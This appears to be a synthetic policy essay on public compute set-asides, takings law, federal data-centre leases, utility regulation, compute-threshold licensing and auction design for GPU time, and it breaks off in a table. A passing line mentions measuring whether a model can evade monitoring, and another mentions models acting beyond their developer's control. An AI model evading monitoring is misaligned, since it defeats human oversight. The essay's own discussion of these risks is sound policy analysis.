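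Some public compute already exists. The National AI Research Resource is an early federal effort to pool government and commercial capacity, and New York has created Empire AI, but both mainly serve researchers. Civic credits would reach more kinds of users, and the builders would pay for them. Goodman describes the idea in only a few sentences and doesn't specify how much a builder would owe or under what law. The legal question is harder, because in both precedents the government had something to give in return.

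### Reserved channels and city streets

When the FCC drew up a national plan for television in 1952, it reserved 242 of the 2,053 local channel assignments for noncommercial educational stations. Nobody owned these channels yet, so the FCC only had to turn away commercial applicants, and no company lost anything it had paid for. Its power to do so came from public control of the frequencies, which the Supreme Court later relied on in Red Lion.

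A reserved channel was of little use without money for a transmitter, a studio and staff, and by 1960 only about fifty educational stations were on the air. The unused channels were still available when Congress began to help pay for equipment in 1962. But a school district that took four years to hire someone who could use its compute credits would lose the computing time set aside for it during those years.

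The cable precedent looks closer to computing, since cable companies built and owned their networks. But they needed a franchise, usually from the city, to run their cables along public streets. New York awarded two franchises for Manhattan in 1970 and obtained public access channels in return. The FCC, which did not control the streets, tried to require access channels through national rules. The Supreme Court struck those rules down in FCC v. Midwest Video (1979) because Congress had not authorised the agency to turn cable operators into common carriers, companies that must carry anybody's messages on equal terms. In 1984 Congress confirmed that franchising authorities may require public, educational and governmental (PEG) channels.

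A data centre usually stands on private land. Its fibre-optic lines cross public streets, but the owner can often rent them from a telecommunications company that already has permission. The builder still depends on the public for planning approval, a grid connection, water and, in many cases, tax relief. The grid connection is probably the scarcest of these, but it normally comes from a power company under state or federal regulation, not from the city whose schools would want the credits.

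That leaves the building permit as the city's main bargaining tool, and it is legally weaker than a franchise. No company has a right to dig up the street, whereas landowners have some right to build on their own land, subject to city regulation.

### A 2% condition on a building permit

Cities attach conditions to permits. A common one requires the developer of a housing estate to give up land for a park or pay towards one. The danger is that officials will withhold a permit until the owner hands over something the city would otherwise have to buy. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, and the Supreme Court has developed a test to stop cities from using permits to get around this requirement.

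The first part of the test comes from Nollan v. California Coastal Commission (1987), in which the Court held that a permit condition needs an "essential nexus" with the harm that would justify refusing the permit. The Nollans wanted to replace a small beach house with a larger one, and the commission agreed on condition that they let the public walk along their stretch of beach. The commission argued that the new house would block the view of the sea from the road. The Court rejected the condition because letting people already on the beach walk across the property would not help people on the road see the water.

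Dolan v. City of Tigard (1994) added a limit on the size of the demand. Florence Dolan wanted to enlarge a plumbing supply shop in Oregon, and the city asked for about a tenth of the plot for flood drainage and a cycle path. A larger shop would attract more traffic, so the path had some connection with the harm, but the city had found only that the path could offset some of that traffic. The Court required the city to show "rough proportionality" between the condition and the effects of the particular project. In Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District (2013), the Court extended both requirements to demands for money.

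Some state courts still exempted conditions that a legislature had imposed by general rule. George Sheetz had to pay a $23,420 traffic fee, set by a county schedule, for permission to put a prefabricated house on his land. In Sheetz v. County of El Dorado (2024), the Court held unanimously that a fee is not exempt from the test merely because a legislature set it. It did not decide whether a general schedule has to fit each project as closely as a condition that officials devise for one owner.

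Suppose a city requires every new data centre to set aside 2% of its computing time, and a company wants to build a 100-megawatt one. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and other equipment, the site would hold about 71,000 chips. The city's share would be the equivalent of about 1,400 chips, or 12.5 million chip-hours a year. At $25,000 a chip and four years of use, the hardware alone for that share would cost the company about $9 million a year.

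A court would probably begin by asking whether the city would owe compensation if it simply took the computing time. The best precedent for the company is Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), in which the Court held that a set-aside requiring raisin growers to hand over part of their crop without payment, in order to support prices, was a taking. The government argued that growers had accepted the condition by choosing to sell raisins, but the Court held that selling raisins is not a special benefit that the government can grant in exchange for giup the right to compensation. The comparison is imperfect because using a company's chips for some hours is less drastic than taking a grower's raisins, but that free use is still worth a good deal of money.

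The set-aside would probably fail, and the nexus would be the city's main difficulty. New houses bring residents who need parks. A data centre brings noise and demand for electricity and water, but it does not increase the local school's need for computing time. The city might argue that large buyers make chips more expensive for everyone, but 71,000 H100s would be less than half a per cent of the capacity in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. The effect on the school's costs would be tiny, and the city could hardly show that 12.5 million chip-hours a year were roughly proportional to it. It could much more easily defend a condition that the company pay for a substation or keep the noise down.

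A requirement to rent out 2% of the capacity at a reduced price would have a better chance in court. In 2015 the California Supreme Court upheld a San Jose ordinance that required developers of 20 or more homes to sell 15% of them at affordable prices. The court treated the ordinance as a limit on how owners use their land, similar to price control, and not as a demand for property, so the tests in Nollan and Dolan did not apply. This is a closer model for compute credits than a park is, because the homes remain private property and the public gets access to some of them. But the ruling is a state precedent, and the US Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

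### Taxes, subsidies and negotiated agreements

The test does not cover ordinary taxes. A state could tax data centres and give the revenue to schools, which could spend it on computing time or on something they need more.

Most states instead offer data centres incentives, usually relief from sales, use or property taxes. The American Economic Liberties Project (2025), which campaigns against monopolies, counted 32 states that do so. No company is entitled to such relief, so a state that asks for compute in return has a much stronger legal position than a city that asks for it in exchange for a permit. The 71,000 chips in the example cost about $1.8 billion, so an exemption from a 6% sales tax would save the company $107 million. The chips behind a 2% set-aside cost $36 million, and running them would add to that, but the company would still save much more than it spent. Whether the state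 could get these terms depends on what its neighbours offer, because a builder who dislikes them can claim an exemption in another state.

Cities can also negotiate a community benefit agreement, a contract in which a developer makes promises, usually in exchange for local support. Brookings' *Why community benefit agreements are necessary for data centers* describes one in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, where Chirisa Technology Parks planned a data centre with a $6 billion commitment from the cloud company CoreWeave. After several months of talks, the developer agreed to use no more than 20,000 gallons of water a day, rely on clean energy and meet strict noise limits. Such a contract could also include computing time, if the town valued it more than other concessions such as noise limits.

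### Leases of federal land

The federal government has more bargaining power where it owns the site, since a landlord can refuse to lease or can ask for compute as part of the rent. President Joe Biden planned to use this power in his order of 14 January 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). The order told the Defense and Energy Departments to look for at least three sites each that they could lease for the most advanced AI data centres, which were to be operating by the end of 2027. The companies were to finance the infrastructure, including new power generation, without raising other people's energy costs. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the order, also titled *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), the leases had to require enough new clean power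 to match the data centre's consumption hour by hour. A city would have had trouble imposing that requirement on privately owned land.

President Donald Trump revoked the order six months later. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) says it would have saddled development with "pages of DEI and climate requirements". The replacement, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), still offers federal land, but without requiring clean power or compute for public use. It lists offtake agreements, in which a buyer commits in advance to purchase a project's output, as a possible form of federal support. The government could obtain compute for public use through such an agreement, but it would have to pay for it.

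The Energy Department picked four of its sites for development: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It hoped to choose partners by the end of 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*, but progress has been slower and uneven:

- At Savannah River, the NNSA (2026), the department's nuclear security agency, chose the contractor Amentum in July 2026 to negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt data centre. It stressed that this was not a final award.
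- At Paducah, the department chose the investment firm Brookfield that same month to develop and run a 1.8-gigawatt campus, with NextEra Energy building the power supply. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) put the private investment at more than $100 billion and expected construction to finish in 2031.
- At Oak Ridge, the department was not accepting the proposals it had solicited, as Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, reported in August 2026.

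The department has also announced a project outside the original four, at Portsmouth, Ohio, according to the Associated Press report *Kentucky uranium enrichment site is being transformed into AI campus* (2026).

The September 2025 call for applications at Idaho invited, but did not require, applicants to discuss providing computational resources for public use (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025, *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers*). For Paducah, the department advertised jobs, tax revenue and surplus electricity for the grid, but did not mention computing time. Two per cent of that campus would be 36 megawatts, eighteen times the 2 megawatts in the 100-megawatt example, and the government could have asked for it without having to satisfy Nollan or Dolan.

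Some critics want much more than 2%. The AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* argues that all data centres on federal land should be publicly owned. Because public infrastructure on federal land is generally exempt from local zoning, the institute also wants Congress to require state and local approval for projects that draw on local aquifers or regional power lines. NOTUS's *Trump Administration Announces Another Data Center on Federal Land* similarly says of Paducah that federal land lets developers avoid permitting battles. Federal ownership of the land therefore gives Washington more power to ask for public compute, but it also reduces neighbouring towns' control over the projects.

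### Data centres in orbit

SpaceX has had to ask the FCC for permission to run data centres in orbit. On 30 January 2026 it applied to launch up to a million solar-powered satellites that would do AI computing. According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), the satellites would communicate mainly by laser with each other and with SpaceX's Starlink network, which would pass the traffic to the ground. SpaceX also asked to use two radio bands, without protection from interference, and to be exempt from the usual deployment deadlines and financial bond.

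The FCC approved the project, now called Starmind, on 25 November 2026. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* reports that SpaceX may use the radio bands only for backup and emergency control of the satellites, and must stop any transmission that causes documented harmful interference. SpaceX must have one working satellite by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, half a million by 2038 and the full million by 2040. These deadlines are more generous than the FCC's ordinary rule, which would have required half the satellites within six years. SpaceX has warned investors that computing in orbit is unproven and may never be profitable, according to a Reuters report cited in Via Satellite's *Daily News Feed* (2026).

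In 1992 Congress required satellite television providers to reserve between 4% and 7% of their channels for noncommercial educational or informational programmes, and a federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1996, relying on Red Lion. Reserving computing time in orbit in the same way would be the most literal application of the broadcasting precedent to compute.

The FCC is unlikely to require builders to set aside computing time on its own authority. Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, reported that the agency considered effects on astronomy and the environment to be outside its jurisdiction, and allocating computing time seems even further from its usual work. The FCC also has less leverage through frequencies than it had over satellite television, whose programmes reached homes by radio. Starmind sends its results to Starlink by laser, which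 is outside the radio spectrum, and uses its own radio bands only for control signals. Results still have to travel from Starlink to the ground, mostly over licensed frequencies, so Congress could attach a condition there. But it would be using control of the radio link to claim a share of privately owned computers, which goes further than reserving some of the channels that the link carries.

### Regulating compute as a public utility

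Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt, bases his argument on the service a company provides, not on anything the state owns. In *AI as a Public Utility*, Sitaraman (2026) points out that American utility law once covered railways, banks, grain elevators and even blacksmiths, as well as water and electricity. There was never a strict test for which businesses it covered, but they tended to supply a service that many other activities depended on. Competition also tended to work poorly, for example because a few firms could serve the whole market most efficiently or because customers found it hard to switch.

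In Munn v. Illinois (1877) the Supreme Court allowed a state to limit prices for the use of property it did not own. The Court upheld maximum charges for storing grain in Chicago, where nine firms controlled the fourteen large elevators and agreed on their prices. A utility's usual duties are to serve everyone who asks, treat similar customers alike and charge reasonable prices. Goodman also recommends non-discrimination and common carrier duties for cloud companies, separately from the credits. These duties have a firmer legal basis than a set-aside.

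Compute fits part of Sitaraman's description. Other businesses increasingly depend on it, and five companies own most of it. Rented chip time is a service, as a railway journey is, but customers can also buy the chips outright. Compute also has more suppliers than Chicago had grain firms, if the smaller cloud companies are counted. As in the cable case, the government would need evidence of a bottleneck. That evidence is probably easier to find for developers whose software and data are tied to a particular cloud than for a customer who wants to rent a thousand chips for a week.

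Price regulation would be awkward too. Regulators commonly let a utility recover its costs plus a fair return, which requires estimating how quickly its equipment loses value. They can do this tolerably well for power lines, which last for decades, but chips age so quickly that a tariff could be out of date before the hearings ended. A duty to serve everyone might also make it harder for a cloud company to refuse a customer it suspects of preparing cyberattacks, unless the law made an exception. Established companies may also welcome being regulated as utilities. Sitaraman acknowledges that some people attribute the whole field to regulatory capture because the regulated businesses can benefit from it, but he thinks this misunderstands laws that have several purposes.

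For Goodman's purpose, the main drawback of utility law is that it only entitles customers to buy at a fair price, so a school with no budget for compute would still have none. Telephone regulation addressed this problem with a subsidy. Since the late 1990s, American telecommunications companies have paid into a fund that gives schools and libraries discounts of 20% to 90% on internet connections and related services, and the Supreme Court upheld the funding system in 2025. Congress could create a similar charge on cloud companies. Schools and local governments could then rent compute from whichever supplier they preferred, and a city would not have to justify reserving 2% of a data centre's chips for its neighbours.

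## Licences for large training runs and for AI chips

Set-asides and utility duties concern who gets to use a data centre, whereas a licence to train an AI model would determine whether the data centre's owner may use it for that purpose. Politicians and AI developers have proposed such licences since 2023. They would do something very different from radio licences, although radio's century of licensing makes it look like an obvious model.

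### What each licence gives its holder

A mobile operator buys a spectrum licence mainly to keep others off its frequencies. It could transmit without one, as pirate radio stations do, but so could everyone else, and its customers would lose their signal to interference. A company that owns chips can already use them, and it has nothing to gain from such protection because chips do not interfere with one another. A training licence would only lift a prohibition that the government had imposed.

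If one operator gets a block of frequencies in Chicago, others can't use it, so governments have to choose among applicants through beauty contests, lotteries or auctions. A regulator could give a training licence to every applicant who met its safety standard, unless it also wanted to cap the total amount of compute. Amateur radio licences work similarly. Anyone can get one by passing an exam, and it doesn't reserve any frequency for the holder.

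Training licences are meant to protect third parties from danger. Somebody might use the finished model to attack a hospital's computers or develop a biological weapon, thieves might steal it, or it might act in ways its developer cannot control. Radio licences also prevent harm to others, but that harm follows directly from the transmission. A second station on an occupied frequency physically ruins reception, usually for other users of the same band. Training a model does not in itself hurt anyone, and whether the resulting model is dangerous is a matter of judgement on which experts disagree.

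The argument for a licence is stronger for AI than it was for radio in two respects. Two neighbouring stations can bargain over interference, as Coase proposed, but an AI developer cannot buy the consent of everyone whom a cyberattack might harm. Mistakes are also harder to reverse, which is a reason to require permission beforehand instead of imposing a penalty afterwards. A frequency is clear as soon as a pirate station stops broadcasting, but if a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training), other people can copy them, and withdrawing the licence will not remove those copies.

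### Proposals to license training

The best-known licensing proposal came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and withdraw licences from developers who broke its safety rules. He said that a compute threshold would be easiest, though it would have to change as algorithms improved, and that he would prefer one based on what the models could do. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licensing in an outline for legislation that September, but Congress did not enact it. Two years after his proposal, however, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

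In 2023 some critics suspected that established companies wanted licences in order to keep competitors out. There is some basis for that suspicion, because a licence only lets a developer do what it could already do before the law existed, but the developer benefits if its rivals fail to qualify. A high threshold reduces this problem because small developers then need no licence, although the threshold may still discourage them from growing.

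Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders are promoting the most ambitious current proposal, the Ban Superintelligence Act. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits to work on "advanced" AI. Its secretary would decide what counts as advanced, could move the threshold as the technology changed, and would have complete access to AI companies' digital and physical infrastructure. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years. Wilkins is not sure that more moderate Democrats will support the Act.

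Other drafts would give the government a veto over releases. Senate negotiators want to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models, Stan reported in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A bill drafted by the AI company Anthropic would let the government stop the release of a model that imminently risks killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Under a veto, the developer can go ahead unless officials act in time, whereas under a licence it has to wait for their approval. Anthropic's test concerns only harm to other people, so the case for it doesn't depend on chips being scarce.

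### Chips that need a licence to run

A government could also attach the licence to the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses AI chips with cryptographic mechanisms that let them work only while they hold a valid digital licence. If the licence covered a limited period or amount of work, a regulator could stop a company from using its chips by declining to renew it.

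O'Gara and colleagues present this as an option if future risks justify it, or for dealing with less trusted actors. The design needs much more research, since it would have to withstand physical tampering by well-equipped attackers, possibly including governments, without exposing the owner's commercial secrets. It would not affect ordinary computers, only high-end AI chips for data centres, which made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023.

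Radio already uses renewable permissions for machines. In the American band between 3.55 and 3.7 GHz, mobile base stations must get permission from an automated database and keep renewing it. If the Navy needs the frequencies for radar, the database signals nearby stations to stop transmitting or switch frequencies within 60 seconds. This is probably the closest technical precedent for a chip licence, and it suggests that machines can follow such a rule without much human involvement.

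However, the base stations have to give way because their signals would disturb the radar, and they can start again when the radar has finished. Chips have no equivalent of the radar, so somebody would have to decide that a company's work was dangerous. Whoever issued the licences could stop a large amount of lawful computing by mistake or for political reasons. Sastry and colleagues list concentrated power among the dangers of controlling compute, and that risk is greater here than with a paper licence, which a company can dispute in court while it goes on working.

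### What legislators adopted instead

Legislators in Europe and the United States have so far preferred reporting and safety duties to licences. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to tell the federal government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

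The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, protect it against theft, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. The developer does not need approval to start training or to release the model, although the Commission can later act to have it restricted or withdrawn.

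California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training in which the model gets rewards for good results) as well as the initial training. Developers above the threshold must publish a report when they release a new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York and Illinois have passed laws with similar aims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules and that mandatory transparency is the right starting point.

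The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, would add independent audits and vary the duties with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of these measures allocates anything, because any number of developers could exceed the threshold, and each one's duties would be the same however many others did.

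### Compute, spectrum and uranium

A broadcaster that hears an intruder on its frequency complains to the FCC, so licensees do some of the regulator's monitoring. A developer that trains a model without permission does not disrupt anyone else's chips, so the violation may go unnoticed. The government would have to find it itself, which is why the physical properties of compute matter so much to those who want to regulate it.

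Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easy to detect, count and withhold, and that it comes from few suppliers. They say these properties could help a government do three things. It could see who is developing advanced AI, for example through reports from cloud companies or an international register of chips. It could direct compute towards beneficial uses. It could also enforce rules, for example by requiring several parties to agree before a risky training run can start. Not all the authors favour these measures, and they recommend leaving small-scale computing alone and controlling compute only where a risk justifies acting in advance.

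Spectrum would not fit their argument very well, and the argument does not depend on it. Transmissions are easy to detect, because any receiver in range can pick them up, and regulators measure frequencies precisely. But excluding people from a frequency takes a law and enforcement, because anyone with a cheap transmitter can use it. Nobody manufactures frequencies either, so a government cannot control them at the factory.

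In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare compute with uranium. Natural uranium is fairly common, but less than 1% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and few countries have the specialised plants needed to raise that share. Silicon is also abundant, but advanced chips come from only a handful of factories. Uranium and advanced chips both have civilian and military uses, and in both cases a government can monitor a physical bottleneck more easily than it can suppress knowledge. Export licences for chips are based on similar reasoning.

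Almost all computing is harmless, and the same chip can train a dangerous model one month and forecast the weather the next. Inspectors therefore learn much less from finding ten thousand AI chips, which probably belong to a cloud company, than from finding weapons-grade uranium.

Uranium also provides a more stable measure than compute. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough to make a bomb. Some experts consider this figure too high because a skilled designer needs less, but the agency has used it for about half a century, which is longer than anyone expects a compute threshold to last.

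### The problem of the unit

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less arithmetic. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 standard tests into a single scale of capability, and then assumed the relationship

C = k log F + b

Here C is a model's capability, F the compute used to train it, k the benefit of using more compute and b the quality of the algorithms. They found k by comparing models within three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in each family shared the same algorithms and data, so differences in capability came mainly from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

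At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP (10²⁶/36) two years later, which is well below even the European threshold.

The estimate is very uncertain. The three Llama families gave central values of 4, 5 and 20, with an overall range of 1 to 50, and Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the highest figures but cannot explain them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of threefold a year. The table shows how much depends on the rate. It assumes that an H100 chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and that the training run lasts 90 days.

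| Improvement per year | Compute needed after two years | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,600 |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 900 |
| 50-fold | 4 × 10²² FLOP | 13 |

Better algorithms also make the training run harder to find. With cooling and other equipment, 32,000 H100s draw about 45 megawatts, which a power company would certainly notice. A run on 900 would need only about 1.3 megawatts and would not stand out on an industrial estate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that to keep detecting models of a given capability, inspectors would have to monitor more compute over time or monitor a large amount from the start. Hardware also performs about 1.3 times as many operations per dollar each year, according to the same paper, so the cost of the run falls even faster than the compute it needs.

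But the calculation may overstate how quickly small projects catch up, because it assumes that an improvement is equally useful at every scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a technique saves about a tenth of the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP but three quarters at 10²⁵. If most progress is like that, someone with 900 chips benefits less from it than the table suggests.

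Spectrum regulators do not have this problem, because they define a licence by the frequencies they are dividing up. An operator with better coding can send more data over 10 MHz, but it still occupies the same frequencies and keeps the same competitors off them.

A compute threshold is more like the power limit on unlicensed devices such as Wi-Fi routers. Power is a good measure of interference, since a watt from a new transmitter disturbs a neighbour's receiver about as much as a watt from an old one on the same frequency. But training compute is only a rough measure of how dangerous a model is, and it becomes less accurate every year.

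### Capable models below 10²⁶

In December 2026 Anthropic released figures suggesting that this is already a practical problem. Most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. The figures accompanied *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), an article by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. He was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that AI companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training.

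Kaplan's data also show that models can become much more capable after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. Radar Digital reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. Comparisons between companies are rough because they measure loss on different data. Even so, a limit on pretraining alone would miss substantial gains in capability, and Kaplan warns that it would encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks.

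The figures led backslashN (2026) to worry, in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, that international agreements based on monitoring compute might already be out of date. Another user replied that the strongest Claude models could still have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Under SB 53, a company that has trained one model above that threshold remains a frontier developer, but it must publish a report on a new release only if that model is above the threshold too.

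Anthropic has concluded that the threshold should be lower. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and had recommended 10²⁵ for large developers since June 2026. McCandlish added that relying on 10²⁶ alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believed the company trained its models more efficiently. This belief is flattering to the company, and outsiders cannot check it while competitors keep their figures secret.

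At sixfold progress a year, dividing the threshold by ten offsets about 15 months of progress. A threshold of 10²⁵ in June 2026 would have covered models roughly as capable as those covered by 10²⁶ in early 2025, and legislators would soon have to lower it again.

The investor David Sacks raised the opposite objection when Anthropic's draft bill circulated in October 2026. He asked whether 10²⁵ was still the frontier and warned that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The European Union already uses that threshold, but Sacks is right that more companies will reach it as computing gets cheaper.

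Sacks and Anthropic want the threshold to serve different purposes. A threshold meant to cover every model with a certain dangerous capability has to fall as algorithms improve, while one meant to cover only the few most advanced developers has to rise with the size of the largest training runs, which O'Gara and colleagues estimate has grown more than fourfold a year over the past decade. If the first threshold fell sixfold a year and the second rose fourfold, the ratio between them would grow by a factor of 24 every year. A legislature has to decide which purpose it wants the threshold to serve before it can choose a number.

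### Thresholds as a first filter

Even so, a compute threshold has a practical advantage over other criteria. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. Counting operations is also cheaper than testing for dangerous capabilities, and a threshold lets a regulator ignore nearly everyone who uses AI chips. Only a handful of companies work on the most advanced models, and O'Gara and colleagues note that each spends hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

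The regulator can then use the threshold as a first filter for choosing which models to examine, as the AI Act does. A developer whose model exceeds the 10²⁵ threshold can argue that it does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. The Commission must also amend the threshold when necessary, for reasons such as better algorithms and hardware. Starting in 2027, a California state department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions in SB 53.

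A compute threshold will still miss some models. Sastry and colleagues warn that narrow models with dangerous capabilities may need little compute, which is presumably why Biden's order set a lower threshold for biological models. A developer can also train a small model on the output of a large one, and a count of the small model's training compute leaves out the compute that went into the large one. A test based on the developer's size, as in the FRONTIER Act, does not become less effective as algorithms improve, but it would overlook a small company with a dangerous model. Anthropic wants to combine measures of what the finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of developing new AI systems it does itself.

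A crude measure like FLOP is much easier to defend as a threshold for reporting than for licensing. If developers above the threshold only have to send in a report, a legislator can set it low, because catching a harmless model by mistake just means some paperwork for its developer. If they need a licence, the same mistake can delay a harmless project for months. A legislator who sets the threshold high enough to avoid such delays will miss more of the dangerous models that the licence was meant to stop.

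## From spectrum auctions to a market for GPU time

A regulator that gives a training licence to every developer who meets its standard doesn't need an auction. The FCC needed one because it could give each frequency in a city to only one operator, and it had already tried choosing that operator through hearings and lotteries. When Congress told it to hold auctions, nobody had a tested method for selling hundreds of related licences. Most of the design it adopted in 1994 came from the economists Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee, who were advising telephone companies that planned to bid.

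Milgrom and Wilson shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in economics. In July 2025 Milgrom's auction design firm, Auctionomics, and OneChronos, which runs an electronic venue for trading shares, announced a plan for a market in time on AI chips (GPUs). Few compute proposals are linked so directly to spectrum policy, and this one borrows a technique from it rather than a legal argument.

### How the FCC sold many licences at once

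The FCC held its first auctions in July 1994 at a Washington hotel. In one, it sold ten nationwide paging licences for $617 million after 47 rounds of bidding over five days. In its 2022 auction, 82 qualified bidders competed for more than 8,000 licences in a sale that lasted a month, according to the FCC's Giulia McHenry in the Technology Policy Institute's *30 Years of Auctions* (2024).

Selling the licences one after another would have been the obvious method, but it had gone badly in 1981, when Sotheby's auctioned leases on seven identical satellite transponders for RCA. The prices ranged from $10.7 million to $14.4 million because bidders had to guess what the later leases would fetch. The FCC annulled the sale, ruling that RCA was charging its customers different prices for the same service. Guessing would have been even harder with mobile licences, since an operator may value the Los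 Angeles licence more if it also gets the one for San Francisco.

The FCC therefore put many licences up for sale together, in what it calls a simultaneous multiple-round auction:

1. In each round, bidders privately submit bids on as many licences as they like, up to a limit that depends on their deposit.
2. The FCC then publishes the highest bid on every licence and sets a somewhat higher minimum for the next round.
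3. A bidder who has lost the lead on one licence can raise its bid or switch to another licence.
4. Every licence stays open until a round passes without a new bid on any of them.

A company that wants one of two similar licences for Chicago will bid on whichever is cheaper at the time, so the prices of the two licences stay close. Bidders also learn from one another's bids what the licences may be worth, which makes them less afraid of overpaying. In the first large sale of mobile telephone licences, which ended in March 1995, the FCC sold 99 licences in 112 rounds for about $7 billion.

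The weakness of rising rounds is that bidders gain by waiting. A bidder who stays silent until the end sees everyone else's bids and reveals nothing, and if every bidder does this, bidding never starts. The FCC prevents this with an activity rule. Each licence counts for a number of points, based on its bandwidth and the population it covers, and each bidder starts with enough points for the licences it might want. A bidder is active on a licence if it holds the highest bid or makes a new one.

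Suppose the rule requires bidders to be active on 80% of their points, and a company with 100 points is active on only 60. It keeps 75 points (60/0.8) for the next round and permanently loses the other 25. A company that wants to buy a large licence at the end therefore has to compete for something of similar size from the beginning.

### Bidding for 16 hours on 1,000 chips

The 1994 design did not let anyone bid for a combination of licences. An example with chips shows the difficulty this causes. Suppose a data centre auctions the use of 1,000 chips in two consecutive 8-hour blocks, one in the evening and one at night. An AI firm has a job that needs all the chips for 16 hours without a break. Both blocks together are worth $40,000 to the firm, or $2.50 per chip-hour. Either block alone is worth only $5,000, because the firm could only run a few small tests in it.

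The firm has two competitors. One wants only the evening block and would pay up to $18,000, and the other wants only the night block and would pay up to $12,000. The two blocks together are worth $40,000 to the firm, more than the $30,000 they are worth to its competitors. But the firm does not know its competitors' limits, and it can bid only on each block separately. If it avoids risk by stopping at $5,000 a block, it loses both, and the chips produce $10,000 less value than they could have. If it keeps bidding on both, it wins them for about $30,000.

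Suppose the night competitor would pay up to $25,000. The firm bids on both blocks again, and the evening competitor drops out at $18,000, but the price of the night block keeps rising. At $22,000, the firm's two bids total $40,000, leaving no profit. If it stops there, it has paid $18,000 for an evening block worth $5,000 to it, a loss of $13,000. It does better to keep bidding, win the night block at about $25,000 and lose $3,000 overall.

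This is the exposure problem, the risk of winning only part of a combination and paying more for that part than it is worth. A cautious firm bids too little to avoid this risk. With a package bid, the firm can offer $40,000 for both blocks and win either both or neither. The auctioneer compares this offer with the best combination of the other bids.

| | Competitors would pay $18,000 and $12,000 | Competitors would pay $18,000 and $25,000 |
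|---|---|---|
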